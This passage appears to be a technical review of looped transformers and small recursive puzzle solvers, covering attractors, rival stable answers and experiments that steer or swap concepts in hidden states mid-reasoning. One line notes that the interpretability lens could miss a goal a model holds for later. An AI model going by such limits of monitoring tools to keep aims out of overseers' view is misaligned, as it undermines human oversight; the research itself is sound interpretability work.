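Yang and colleagues tried to train models to be stable. Their method, STARS, varies the number of loops at random and adds the spectral-radius penalty described earlier to the usual prediction error. On four-digit addition, the resulting model stayed at 100% accuracy however long it ran, and its state converged to a fixed point. They then fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B and averaged its accuracy over five sets of maths problems. When the number of loops rose from four to eight, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 53.0%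 with ordinary fine-tuning and from 74.2% to 65.6% with STARS. STARS therefore raised peak accuracy and cut the drop by about half, but the model's answers were still not fully stable.

They had first tried penalising the distance between successive states, which barely helped. That penalty discourages movement along the path a state takes, but it does not require nearby states to return, which is what the spectral radius measures. A state can therefore settle without being an attractor.

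STARS may make a looped model more reliable over long runs but also make brief corrections to its state less effective, because a smaller spectral radius makes small one-off pushes fade faster. The published experiments measure accuracy, not the response to steering, so this effect on steering is a prediction from theory.

### Different starting states, same end point

Researchers also run the same prompt from many different starting states, because a run that settles from one starting state doesn't prove that its end state is an attractor or rule out other stable answers.

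Huginn's designers took the idea of path independence from *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022). The paper's definition allows the shared destination to be a repeating cycle as well as a fixed point, so an orbit does not rule out path independence. To measure it, Anil, Pokle and colleagues let a network settle on two inputs, swap the two final states, and run the network again on the original inputs. They then compute the cosine similarity between the new end points and the old ones. The test is demanding because each run begins from a state that had settled on the other input, and a self-sustaining answer would tend to survive the swap.

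Across small networks that solved tasks such as mazes, higher scores on this test correlated with better accuracy on problems harder than those in training. Accuracy on these harder problems rose when training was changed to promote path independence and fell when training penalized it. Developers who want extra loops to improve accuracy therefore have a reason to avoid competing stable answers to the same problem, whether or not they care about steering.

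Geiping and colleagues restarted Huginn from several random states and found the same fixed points, orbits and drifts each time. If this holds generally, the prompt determines where Huginn ends up, and Huginn recomputes its answer from the prompt instead of staying at one of several answers it might have reached. This suggests that the input sets the fixed point, but the evidence comes from a few examples. Random starts can also miss another basin, so Anil and colleagues' swap would be a better test.

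Ouro lacks input injection, so the question enters only through its starting state. If Ouro were path independent, its final state would not depend on its starting state, and the question would be lost. Changing Ouro's state partway through, as later experiments do, is a more direct way to look for rival answers.

Looped transformers can have rival decisions in principle. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, followed the fixed point of the disfavoured decision in trained networks as a parameter *h* increased. In some networks, the fixed point met a saddle and vanished, in the same kind of fold that removed the positive state of the one-unit network. In others, it became unstable, and the state kept moving within bounds without settling. The disfavoured decision therefore had its own fixed point before it was lost. If that point was stable,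 the network was not path-independent.

Rival attractors also occur when an ordinary language model repeatedly takes the weighted average of its own next-token predictions as input. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, proved that for one setting of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, a two-step cycle and a three-step cycle both attract nearby states. Jones notes that a looped transformer updates its state differently, so the proof does not apply to Huginn or Ouro.

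Even perfect path independence in Huginn would apply to only one token at a time. The model normally starts from fresh noise at each new token, but the updates also draw on earlier tokens through attention, including words the model has written. If it committed to an answer several words ago, that commitment is now part of the input that determines the fixed point, so restarting the current token's state would not remove it.

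## Competing stable answers in small recursive puzzle solvers

Puzzle solvers such as HRM and TRM write no words, so any commitment must be in the hidden state. A simple program can check whether the grid decoded after each round follows the puzzle's rules. These small networks provide the clearest evidence so far that an answer can be an attractor, and that a single puzzle can have several such answers.

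### Rival answers to one Sudoku

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied HRM on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus. They treat one full round of its fast and slow modules, called a segment, as a single update:

$$z^{i+1} = F(z^i, \tilde x).$$

Here *z*ⁱ is the high-level state after *i* segments and *x̃* is the encoded puzzle, which HRM takes as input at every segment. The state always starts from the same value, and HRM normally runs for up to 16 segments.

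On a single hard puzzle, HRM's error typically drops quickly at first, stays level for many segments, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never reaches it. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls a little with each segment, as it would if HRM improved each grid steadily, but this average is smooth only because the sudden drops come at different times.

Ren and Liu plotted the state's path along the two directions in which it varied most and found four kinds of run. Some reach the solution within a few segments. Others stay near one point for a long time, then jump away and solve the puzzle almost at once. Some failed runs wander or oscillate without settling, and others settle at a spurious fixed point.

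To test whether such points attract nearby states, they started HRM's state from many places on the plotted plane, using a puzzle on which it had lingered before succeeding. States that began nearer the correct point reached it in one or two segments. Those that began nearer the wrong point moved there first and stayed for a long and variable time, and some never left. A clear boundary separated the two groups. The puzzle and the weights were the same in every run, so the starting state alone determined the outcome.

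This looks like two basins of attraction, but the wrong point may not be a true attractor. HRM's update is deterministic, so a run that has settled into a true attractor cannot leave it, and HRM's normal run on this puzzle did leave the wrong point. For that run, the point may have been a saddle or a ghost, where the state moves slowly before escaping. The runs that never escaped are better evidence of true attractors, although some of them might also have escaped if they had run longer.

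Ren and Liu also looked for a reason why a wrong grid should hold the state. They counted rule conflicts with

$$E = \sum_u \sum_{d=1}^{9} \max(0,\; n_d(u) - 1),$$

where *n*_d(*u*) is the number of times digit *d* appears in a row, column or box *u*. A row with three 7s adds 2, and a grid that obeys the rules scores 0. Along the straight line from the wrong point to the correct one, *E* first rose slightly and then fell to 0, so the wrong point lay in a shallow dip behind a low barrier. Barriers like this are natural in Sudoku. If several wrong digits fit together, correcting one of them creates duplicates until the others change as well.

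The barrier does not measure basin depth. Hopfield's update provably lowers its energy, but nobody has shown that HRM's update lowers *E*, and Ren and Liu say it would be premature to claim that it does. The count also ignores the puzzle's clues. In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a TRM run that settled on a wrong grid with no conflicts, because it had overwritten a clue.

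### Correct answers that do not last

On the hard test puzzles, HRM kept a correct grid once it found one. But when Ren and Liu gave the same model Sudokus with only one row or one cell missing, it stayed on the correct solution only about 75% of the time. In some runs, it solved the puzzle within two segments and then replaced correct digits with wrong ones. In rarer cases, it never solved a puzzle with a single empty cell. For these puzzles, the correct answer was not a fixed point.

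HRM probably abandoned correct answers because of how it was trained. It had practised only on very hard puzzles, and each training step adjusted the weights for one segment at a time, so it had little practice in leaving a nearly finished grid alone. Ren and Liu added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in. HRM then stopped abandoning correct answers, and its accuracy on the hard puzzles rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. Evidently these networks have to learn to keep a correct answer. On mazes, losing a correct answer was the main cause of failure, and spurious attractors were rarer.

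### Fresh attempts and early hypotheses

Ren and Liu found that pushing HRM's state in arbitrary directions usually disrupted the computation rather than freeing the state from a wrong attractor. The pushes did help HRM solve a few puzzles it had failed, but not reliably.

They had more success with fresh runs. One method relabels the digits, for example by swapping every 1 with every 7, solves the new puzzle and translates the answer back. The logic of the puzzle is unchanged, but HRM represents each digit by an unrelated vector, so the state takes a different path. Another method runs the puzzle through ten versions of the network saved at different points in training. In both cases, the runs that finish vote on the answer. Together with the easier training puzzles, these methods raised accuracy to 96.9%:

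| Attempts at each puzzle | Original training | Easier puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten saved versions of the network | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelled copies | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both methods | 85.4% | 96.9% |

HRM could therefore solve many of the puzzles it had failed if its state took another path. Each attempt starts again and never visits the old state, so these results do not show that HRM can leave a state it has settled into.

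TRM also seems to settle on an approach early. *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* analyses it with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into simpler features. An initial hypothesis appears early, and the features then repeat roughly the same pattern, which mostly stabilises the solution without improving it. Runs from different starting states separate within the first few steps, and failed runs plateau at high error. Adding noise to the initial answer and making several attempts brought an unmodified TRM close to the best accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme.

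### Which failed runs are trapped?

A plateau in the error does not prove that the state has reached an attractor. Shi and colleagues ran TRM for 6,400 steps instead of its usual 16, with a rule checker to pick out any correct grid along the way. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 86.0% to 98.2%, so most of the failures at 16 steps were unfinished runs. The extra steps did not help on Maze-Hard, a set of large mazes, where accuracy stayed at 91.6%.

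One trained TRM still failed 4,320 Sudokus after a similar amount of computation. The state was still moving irregularly in 4,073 of these runs and had settled near a fixed point in only 239. The moving runs were also hard to dislodge, with only 0.13% ending on a correct answer after random pushes as long as the state vector itself. A run can apparently stay stuck in a wrong region of the state space even if its state never settles.

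The 239 settled states are the best candidates for wrong attractors. Their estimated spectral radii were all below 1, with a median of 0.92, although the calculation converged for only 128 of them. Shi and colleagues gave each state 16 random pushes at each of seven sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the state's length, and then ran 64 more steps. All 26,768 runs ended with the original wrong answer, and none passed through a correct one.

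The state itself returned to its original neighbourhood in 75% of runs after the smallest pushes but in only 6.8% after the largest. Some of the states that did not return may have settled elsewhere with the same decoded answer. Others were probably still returning, since a spectral radius of 0.92 leaves about 0.5% of a disturbance in the slowest direction after 64 steps, which is too much for such a strict test. Checking only the answer can therefore show that the answer resists a push, but not that the state has returned to one particular attractor.

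Random pushes are also a weak test in such a large state. Shi and colleagues used the known solution to choose the direction of the push and rescued some runs that had resisted every random push. When they pushed the answer part of the state at different points in failed runs, the chance of recovery dropped sharply after only two steps.

### Same input, different histories

Shi and colleagues also tried the one-unit network's switching test on TRM. They wrote a guessed digit into one empty cell, as if it were another clue. The digit stays in the input at every step, so it acts as a sustained push. They ran each modified puzzle for 512 steps from the failed state and again from TRM's usual starting state.

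For the 239 settled failures, the guessed digit was correct in 602 trials. Fresh runs solved 73.9% of these, while runs from the settled wrong state solved none. Across all trials, including those with wrong digits, 98.3% of runs from the settled wrong state settled on the same wrong grid again. The failures that had kept moving were easier to correct. With a correct digit, 50.4% of runs from the failed state succeeded, compared with 61.3% of fresh runs.

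Shi and colleagues then removed the extra digit from the runs that had settled on a correct answer. In 98.0% of them, the state stayed at rest on that answer. This showed that 203 of the puzzles TRM had originally failed by settling on a wrong grid also had a correct resting state for exactly the same input. The estimated spectral radius was below 1 at both the correct and the wrong states.

This is stronger evidence of multistability than the boundary in Ren and Liu's plot, because it uses the full hidden state and many puzzles. But it doesn't prove multistability, since the states are only approximately fixed and many of the spectral estimates had not fully converged.

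The result also shows that receiving the puzzle at every step (input injection) does not guarantee that TRM will correct a wrong answer, even when an added clue contradicts that answer. HRM and TRM normally start from a fixed state, so an ordinary run gives only one answer per puzzle and would not reveal the other stable answers.

Correct answers resisted misleading clues just as wrong answers had resisted a helpful one. Shi and colleagues started from 431 puzzles that TRM had already solved and tried 6,896 misleading digits, one at a time. Every run from the solved state still ended with the correct answer, but only 15.1% of fresh runs with the same misleading digits did.

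Other versions of TRM resisted less. In one trained on mazes, 25 hints worked from a fresh start, and 20 of those also worked from the failed state. These hints still worked when the researchers removed them after 16 steps, so a temporary change to the input could have a lasting effect. One step with the hint rescued 6 of 16 mazes, while random pushes of the same size rescued none in 128 attempts, so the direction of the change evidently mattered more than its size.

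### Proof that a wrong attractor can disappear

A hint can fail because the wrong attractor survives it. To see when it does not, Shi and colleagues blended the encodings of the original and modified puzzles:

$$e_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,e(x) + \lambda\,e(x_H).$$

The network receives the original puzzle *x* at *λ* = 0 and the version with the hint, *x*_H, at *λ* = 1. As *λ* increased in one maze, the wrong fixed point met an unstable fixed point at *λ* ≈ 0.796, and both vanished in a fold. In one Sudoku, a second attracting state with the same wrong answer appeared at about 0.684, before the original wrong state vanished at about 0.697. The second state lasted to *λ* = 1, so losing the original state did not eliminate the wrong answer.

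These calculations are subject to rounding errors. To obtain proofs, Shi and colleagues trained six much smaller networks, with hidden states of 256 or 512 numbers, on 4×4 Sudokus. They used interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain the true value. Each complete certificate proves that an attracting fixed point with a wrong answer merges with an unstable fixed point at a critical value of *λ*, and that neither exists nearby once *λ* passes that value.

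They obtained 51 certificates, 42 with a correct added digit and nine with a wrong one. To see which answer the network would reach next, they restarted it from the original wrong state with *λ* up to 0.02 beyond the critical value and ran 512 updates:

| Added digit | Certificates | Ended on the correct answer | Ended on a different wrong answer | Ended on the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
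| Correct | 42 | 31 | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The certificates prove that changing the input can eliminate a wrong attractor, but they do not establish how often it does. Each proof covers only a small region around one fold, so other wrong attractors may exist elsewhere. The researchers also selected the cases to study the mechanism, and they detected a fold in only 48 of the 264 cases with a correct digit. The answers in the table come from ordinary test runs, and about a quarter of the runs with a correct digit still ended on a wrong answer.

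Input-Conditioned Search, the practical method that Shi and colleagues propose, restarts TRM with different guessed digits or equivalent versions of the puzzle rather than freeing a trapped state. It then uses the network's own scores to choose an answer. This raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 86.0% to 99.7% without retraining.

### Training the network so that solutions attract

Wrong attractors can come from a mismatch between training and use. In *Flow Reasoning Models*, Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues (2026) trained a network that gradually turns random noise into a solved puzzle and receives its own previous guess at each step. In standard training, that guess comes from a single pass over a mixture of noise and the true solution, but in use it comes from many rounds of the network's own output, including confident mistakes it was never trained to correct. With standard training,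 successive guesses became more alike while the error grew, and the model solved only 32.6% of Sudoku-Extreme.

Helbling and colleagues then trained the same network on guesses from its own multi-step runs, a method they call Fixed-Point Forcing, and accuracy rose to 99.2%. They also tested how well the size of the latest change separated correct answers from wrong ones, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The score rose from 0.50 to 1.00, so settling went from uninformative to an almost perfect sign of a correct answer. These results cover only the states that normal runs reach, so wrong attractors could still exist elsewhere.

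In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) try to widen the basins of correct answers by starting training runs from random states and adding a little noise at each step. On mazes with only one shortest path, this raised accuracy from 44.9% to 82.2%, and a measure of how much the outcome depended on the starting state fell from 28.6% to 1.3%. Accuracy on Sudoku rose only slightly, from 84.8% to 86.4%. With four times as many steps and 128 random starts per puzzle, accuracy reached 99.8% on Sudoku and 93.0% on the mazes.

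Huang and colleagues also looked for wrong attractors by running a sample of Sudokus from many random starts. For some puzzles, no run reached a correct attractor. For others, correct and wrong attractors coexisted, or the correct one had a narrow basin. In the most favourable puzzles, one broad basin led to the solution. Extra starts can help when the correct basin is hard to reach, but only if a correct attractor exists.

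Huang and colleagues choose among many runs by picking the one that has settled most completely. Where the update contracts distances, a short next step means a fixed point is near, but that fixed point may be wrong. Some runs of ordinary TRM settled on wrong answers, so this rule could do worse than a majority vote, and it became reliable only after the new training.

Other designs build settling into the computation. The Attractor Models in *Solve the Loop* use a numerical solver to find a fixed point directly. With 27 million parameters, they solved 91.4% of Sudoku-Extreme and 93.1% of Maze-Hard. It is unclear from these scores whether the remaining failures settled on wrong answers. Shi and colleagues corrected an error in the released code and retested the design. It solved 80.7% of Maze-Hard when a rule checker chose among its answers, but only 53.6% when the model had to choose for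 itself, because it often produced a valid path but returned an invalid one.

FPRM, which Park and Rusch used in their oscillation tests, comes from *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026). According to *Fixed-Point Reasoning*, a conference paper on the same model, stopping at a fixed point lets FPRM take more steps on harder problems. In the comparison by Helbling and colleagues, it solved 94.2% of Sudoku-Extreme. But *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) questions whether FPRM stops at true fixed points, since it also shrinks its step size as it runs. If a model takes 1% of a proposed step of length 1, its state moves by only 0.01, even though the full step would still change it substantially.

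The Contraction Mapping Model relies on training penalties for its stable equilibrium. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Es'kin and Smorkalov, 2026) reports that it scores 93.7% on Sudoku-Extreme with 5 million parameters. But guaranteeing a single stable state can make a solver useless. In *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), a strong enough input signal made the update converge to the same fixed point from every start, as the theory predicted, but that fixed point no longer solved the puzzle.

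### How far the puzzle results extend

These solvers are much smaller than Huginn or Ouro, but their hidden states are still high-dimensional. HRM's high-level state has 512 numbers for each of 81 cells, more than 41,000 in total. Ren and Liu's picture of rival basins shows a two-dimensional slice of that space, so a boundary that looks simple in the slice may be complicated elsewhere. Similarly, two points that look close on a projected path may be far apart in the dimensions left out.

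The tasks are also unusual because a Sudoku has one right answer, while many questions put to a language model have several acceptable ones. Training rewards these networks for producing the right answer after every segment, which directly encourages them to keep an answer once they have found it.

Some mazes have more than one shortest path, but training on the original Maze-Hard data rewards only one of them. Shi and colleagues found that when standard TRMs gave a different answer, which was sometimes a valid alternative, they returned to it after a push in 95–100% of cases. When TRM was retrained on the same mazes with a randomly chosen shortest path as the target for each, the figure fell to 51.6%. The retrained model was also much less accurate, solving only 53.1% of the mazes. Since the mazes were the same, how firmly a network holds an answer depends partly on which answers its training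 rewarded.

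## Interventions: what happens when the hidden state is changed mid-reasoning

To change a language model's answer partway through its loops, researchers first have to find out how the hidden state represents that answer, because the state does not decode to a grid that a simple program can check. Wang and Reid did this for Ouro and Huginn, then swapped concepts, removed them and replaced the prompt while the models were running. Their experiments are the most direct test so far of whether a looped language model resists changes to its state.

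### Finding the direction for a concept

Their main tool is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed for ordinary transformers. It is a Jacobian between two layers: for a state at layer *v* and a later target layer *t*, it records how much a tiny change in each entry of the earlier state alters each entry of the later one. These numbers vary with the text, so Wang and Reid averaged them over 1,000 passages:

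$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right].$$

To read a state, they multiply it by this average, which estimates the state's effect on the target layer, and then apply the model's usual conversion from states to words. The highest-ranked words show which concepts are influencing the output. To write a concept into a state, they work backwards from *u*, the vector the model uses to score the concept's word at the output:

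$$d = \frac{J_v^\top u}{\|J_v^\top u\|}.$$

On average, a small push at layer *v* favours that word most if it points along *d*.

In one test prompt, Ouro must name the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". In the first loop, the lens shows words such as "boots" and "shoe". In the second, it shows "Italy", which appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model has apparently worked out an intermediate concept it needs for the answer.

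The average is reliable only over a limited distance. Ouro's training makes the state at the end of each loop close to a readable next token, and the next loop converts it back into an internal form. A lens that spans this boundary fails to detect "Italy", even though the concept is present on both sides. Wang and Reid therefore fitted a separate lens for each loop. In Huginn, a lens works only for about the last two loops before its target, so they fitted several lenses.

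### Swapping a concept in Ouro

Wang and Reid then used questions whose answers depend on an intermediate concept. For example, if a question depends on France and asks for a capital, replacing France with Japan should change the answer from Paris to Tokyo. They measured how much of the state lay along the original concept's direction and moved that amount to the new concept's direction. They counted a trial as a success only if the model gave the answer the new concept implied.

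They made this change at every token position and across a band of middle layers in each chosen loop, so no unchanged tokens were left to restore the concept. In mice, by contrast, the undisturbed hemisphere can restore the disturbed one.

When they held the swap through loops 2, 3 and 4, the answer changed in 38% of 192 trials. This is close to the 42% they found in Qwen3.6-27B, which has no loops. Swapping the concept in only one loop worked less often, with success rates of 21% in loop 2, 29% in loop 3 and 25% in loop 4. The results also varied a good deal by category, each of which had 48 trials:

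| Loops changed | Countries | Months | Animals | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 0 |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 2, 3 and 4, at double strength | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Nearly all of the benefit of a sustained swap came from months and animals. For countries, changing loop 2 alone worked almost as well as changing all three loops, so the new concept's effect often lasted through two more loops without another swap. Ouro therefore does not always return to its original answer after a single swap.

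Some of the difference between categories may come from how far a swap moves the state. The directions for two months are more alike (average cosine 0.67) than those for two countries (0.36). Moving a fixed amount from one direction to another shifts the state by a distance proportional to √(2 − 2*c*), where *c* is the cosine, so a swap between months moves the state about 28% less than a swap between countries. Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because single-loop swaps of animals usually failed even though the directions for animals are about as distinct (0.39) as those for countries.

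Doubling the strength of the sustained swap reduced its success rate to 7%. The stronger swap may have moved the state into a region that later layers could not use. Failure at one strength is weak evidence of resistance, so researchers need to test several strengths. Ouro also answered only 42 of 64 questions correctly without intervention, so some swaps may have failed on questions it could not answer anyway.

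### Two causes of failure

To find out why the single-loop swaps failed, Wang and Reid decoded the state at the end of every loop and recorded where the original and new answers ranked among all possible next tokens. Without a swap, the original answer typically ranked first by the end of loop 2.

In the trials where a swap in loop 2 alone failed, the swap worked at first, and the new answer reached a median rank of 7 by the end of that loop. By the end of loop 4, it had fallen to 44 and the original answer ranked first again. Wang and Reid conclude that the later loops rederived the original answer from the context.

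Swaps in loop 4 must fail for another reason, because the model has no later loop in which to derive the original answer again. In those failures, the original answer already ranked first when loop 4 began, and the swap raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11. The change was too weak to displace an answer that had already settled. Swaps in loop 3 had the highest success rate of the three, perhaps because the answer is less settled than in loop 4 and only one loop remains for recomputation. However, the differences between the single-loop rates are small enough to be noise. When a sustained swap succeeded, the original answer fell to a median rank of 294.

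The recovery after loop 2 is consistent with an attractor, but the later loops could also have worked out the answer again, because the swap replaced an intermediate concept and left much of the question's other content in the state. A self-sustaining answer would persist even if the question changed. Testing this would require transplanting the parts of Ouro's state that carry the question.

The failures in loop 4 could also occur without an attractor. In the earlier example of three candidate answers, nothing pulled the scores back, but the leader stayed ahead because its rivals did not gain enough. Similarly, a settled answer in Ouro may have too large a lead for a swap of this size to overcome.

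### Removing one direction or ten

Wang and Reid also removed concepts without replacing them. They took 42 prompts that Ouro had answered correctly and deleted the direction of the concept each question was about. Deleting it in loop 2 alone left all 42 answers correct, deleting it in the last loop alone left 32 correct, and deleting it in every targeted loop left 30 correct. Deleting an unrelated word's direction changed no answers, so the effect was specific to the concept.

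Ouro is less robust to early changes than the loop 2 result alone suggests. Wang and Reid next removed, all at once, the ten word directions that best reconstructed each state. When they did this only in loop 2, just 6 of the 42 answers remained correct. Removing ten random word directions from all the targeted loops left 37 correct, so the damage depended on which directions were removed.

Later loops can evidently restore one missing direction but not ten. The prompt enters Ouro only once, so later loops have to recompute the answer from what remains in the state, and removing ten directions at every token probably removes information they need. This experiment does not show that a basin exists, because the ten-direction change was also larger and may simply have destroyed information. If there is a basin, the state may stay inside it after a push along one direction but leave after a push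 of similar size spread over ten.

The results also held when Wang and Reid repeated the experiments on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a version with further training on reasoning. Sustained swaps succeeded in 35% of trials, while swaps in loop 2 alone succeeded in 17%. Removing one direction in loop 2 left 97% of answers correct, while removing ten left 11% correct.

### Replacing Huginn's prompt partway through

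Wang and Reid learned less from the concept swaps on Huginn, which they ran for 16 loops. A swap near the end of the run changed the answer in 13% of trials, and adding swaps at several earlier points did not raise that rate. An earlier swap alone worked in only 3%. Huginn may have erased the early changes, but they may also have failed because the direction for a concept is accurate only near the lens's target. Huginn answered only 28 of the 64 unaltered questions correctly, which further limits the possible success rate.

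Input injection allows a cleaner test because researchers can alter the encoded prompt between loops without touching the hidden state. Wang and Reid cut the injected prompt to zero from loop 8 onwards. The correct answer's median rank in the lens readings had been 11 until then. It fell to 2,749 within one loop and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. Reducing the prompt to a quarter of its normal strength also destroyed the output for all eight test prompts, even when the reduction applied only to the last four loops. At three-quarters strength, at least seven of the eight prompts still produced the original next token.

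A self-sustaining answer should last after the input is removed, as the positive state of the one-unit network does with *w* = 2 and *s* = 0. Huginn's answer did not last when its prompt was removed. However, Huginn was never trained without its prompt, so removing it may have disrupted the computation in ways unrelated to memory.

Wang and Reid's next experiment avoided this problem by replacing the injected prompt with another ordinary prompt. They used three pairs of prompts, with the two prompts in each pair equal in length and differing in one word. From a chosen loop onwards, Huginn received the other prompt in the pair but kept its hidden state. In all 30 configurations, the final output changed to the new prompt's answer, even when the replacement began at loop 12. The old answer faded within about two loops, and the new one ranked first or nearly first within about four.

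This is the switching test from the one-unit network, and Huginn behaved like the *w* = 0.8 version, whose state followed its input. Huginn's answer seems to last through many loops because each loop recomputes it from the same prompt, which suggests a fixed point set by the input rather than a self-sustaining commitment. Wang and Reid similarly describe the state as continuously recomputed, with a memory of about two loops.

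Huginn would therefore probably recover from a small one-off push to its hidden state by deriving its answer from the prompt again. But it should still change its answer if the prompt is corrected while enough loops remain.

### How far the prompt replacements go

The 30 configurations come from three pairs of prompts. Each pair appeared in both orders and with several starting loops, so they are not 30 independent tests. The prompts were also simple. Huginn can work out an easy fact, such as the capital of the country famous for sushi, within two or three loops, and such a question is unlikely to produce several stable answers.

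Input injection alone does not rule out rival answers, since TRM settled on wrong grids even with it. Huginn might develop rival answers on prompts that have several plausible readings or require a long chain of deductions.

Replacing a word may also have been too strong a change to reveal weak self-sustaining states. A more sensitive test would blend the old and new prompts in small steps, as Shi and colleagues did with their puzzles, and compare Huginn's settled state with that of a fresh run at each step.

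Wang and Reid tested one pretrained model of each design, Ouro and Huginn. The two models differ in input injection, but also in size, training data and how training treated intermediate states, so the experiments do not show that injection causes the difference in their results. Training matched models with and without injection could show whether it does.

The lens also cannot detect information that is not currently affecting the next token, so, as Wang and Reid point out, it cannot distinguish a concept the model is holding but not using from one it is not holding. It could therefore miss a goal that the model keeps for later, which makes these experiments better evidence about immediate answers than about long-term aims.

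### Changing what the model is about to say

One change to a model's state may affect its output while another does not, for reasons unrelated to attractors. Wang and Reid asked models to report a concept and replaced the one each model was about to name with another. The new concept ranked among Huginn's top five words in 98% of trials. But when they injected a concept that Huginn was not processing and asked what it was thinking of, none of the 97 concepts tested ranked near the top of its answers. In Ouro, the injected concept ranked first in 31% of trials.

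Making the injection stronger helped little in Huginn. For the concept "lightning", the weakest injection raised the word's rank from 15,969 to 3,755, and one 16 times stronger raised it only to 3,151. In Ouro, the same range of strengths raised the word from 7,524 without an injection to 8.

Huginn's early plateau may not reflect a restoring force, because Qwen also failed this test and has no loops. Wang and Reid suggest that training explains the difference, since Ouro was the only one of the three models that had learned to produce a readable prediction after every loop. This explanation rests on three models that differ in many other ways. Still, the result shows why failed steering in a looped model should be compared with steering in an ordinary transformer.

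### Redirecting a block that would otherwise repeat its answer

A looped model uses the same weights in every loop, but its computation can change because the state entering each loop differs. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested whether changing that state can make a fixed block perform a different computation. Their small transformers had to follow arrows from node to node in a graph and report the node eight steps from the start.

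After training, they froze the block and trained an additional linear map *J*, so that the next update became

$$h_{t+1} = F(J(h_t)).$$

*J* changes each token's vector separately, so the frozen block still has to look up the arrows in the graph. In one selected model, a single extra loop advanced the answer by one node in 48.2% of cases without *J* and 99.6% with it. A different map advanced the answer by two nodes with 98.2% accuracy.

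Wu and colleagues ran a stricter test on models that had learned only to give the final answer. When run for another loop without *J*, the models kept the answer they had reached. With *J*, they advanced one node in 66.5% of cases and two nodes in 50.5%. An answer that is stable when undisturbed can therefore still change after a well-chosen push. The experiments don't show whether the original state was an attractor, because they did not test whether the models returned to it after other pushes.

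The maps steered the model less reliably when Wu and colleagues used them repeatedly. By the third use, the one-node map was correct in 56.3% of cases and the two-node map in 23.6%. After eight uses of a mixture of the two, accuracy was 10.1%. The maps had been trained for one additional loop, and each use may have left the next with a state slightly less like those in training, so these errors do not necessarily mean that the model was returning to an earlier answer. Even maps that Wu and colleagues trained for repeated use on a related graph task became unreliable beyond the training range. Their accuracy fell from 97.4% at loops 9–16 to 35.1% at loops 17–32.

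Much of the steering worked by changing attention, which determines how much information each token takes from the others. When Wu and colleagues copied only the attention patterns from a two-node run into a one-node run, the share of two-node answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9%. They also fine-tuned a version of Ouro to track a letter as it passed from person to person. Without steering, this model got none of 256 answers right. It got 251 right with the full steering method and 248 when they copied the attention patterns of 16 selected heads.

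This suggests that a small change could have a lasting effect by making a token attend to different information. The next loop may then compute a different answer from an otherwise similar state. A steering vector that moves the state just as far without changing attention might have much less effect.

Whether steering worked also depended on what the model had learned before Wu and colleagues froze it. They trained another version of Ouro to cancel pairs of opposite words in a sequence, then added a map to extend the task to more steps. Accuracy on the additional steps was 98.0% when the original training had rewarded only the requested answer, but 7.8% when they had trained the model to cancel exactly one pair per loop. The second model may have failed because it had not learned a computation that the push could select, which is a simpler explanation than resistance to the push.

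### Changing how information enters the loop

The prompt itself can act as a sustained push when a model receives it at every loop. Kim, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers with Source-Centered State Evolution*, measure this effect from a reference state called an anchor. The anchor *h*\* depends on the prompt but stays the same throughout the run, and the model's distance from it is

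$$\Delta_t = h_t - h^*.$$

If the state starts exactly at the anchor, Δ is zero, but in a model that adds the prompt again at every loop, the next update will generally move the state away. Kim and colleagues started one small trained model at its anchors for six test inputs, and the states mostly kept moving in the direction of this initial push. When they changed the strength of the injected prompt during the run, the displacement it caused grew or shrank with it.

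Their alternative design uses the prompt to set the anchor and the starting state, then stops injecting it. Its update has the form

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + s\,G(\Delta_t), \qquad G(0)=0,$$

where *G* is the shared block and *s* sets the size of each step. If Δ is zero, it stays zero, so the anchor is a fixed point by construction.

The anchor can be a fixed point without being an attractor. If *s* *G*(Δ) were 0.5Δ, for example, a deviation of zero would stay at zero, but any other deviation would grow by half at each loop. In practice, the model needs its state to be away from the anchor. When Kim and colleagues forced it to start there, it could do no useful computation in the loops, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 294 after eight loops instead of 155.

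Kim and colleagues did not test steering. Their model does not receive the prompt again, so it has less opportunity than Huginn to correct a changed state using an intact copy of the question. A change might therefore last longer, but it could also fade or grow, depending on *G*.

Song, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *StateLoop*, add a separate memory to a looped model. Each token has a persistent state *S* alongside its main hidden state. At every loop, a gate *g* decides how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information *P* to add:

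$$S^{k+1} = g^k S^k + (1-g^k)P^k.$$

At the start of training, the slowest entries keep about 99.7% of their value in each loop, and the fastest keep about 30%. If a push did not change *g* or *P*, the slowest entries would keep 98% of the push after seven loops, and the fastest would keep almost none. In a trained model, the gates have different values and the memory affects later values of *P*, so this calculation shows only that the design makes long retention possible.

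Song and colleagues tested a trained seven-loop model by replacing its memory with a rescaled copy from the previous loop. A single replacement near the middle of the run raised perplexity only from 9.04 to 9.08. Reusing an old memory in all the remaining loops raised it to 18.41.

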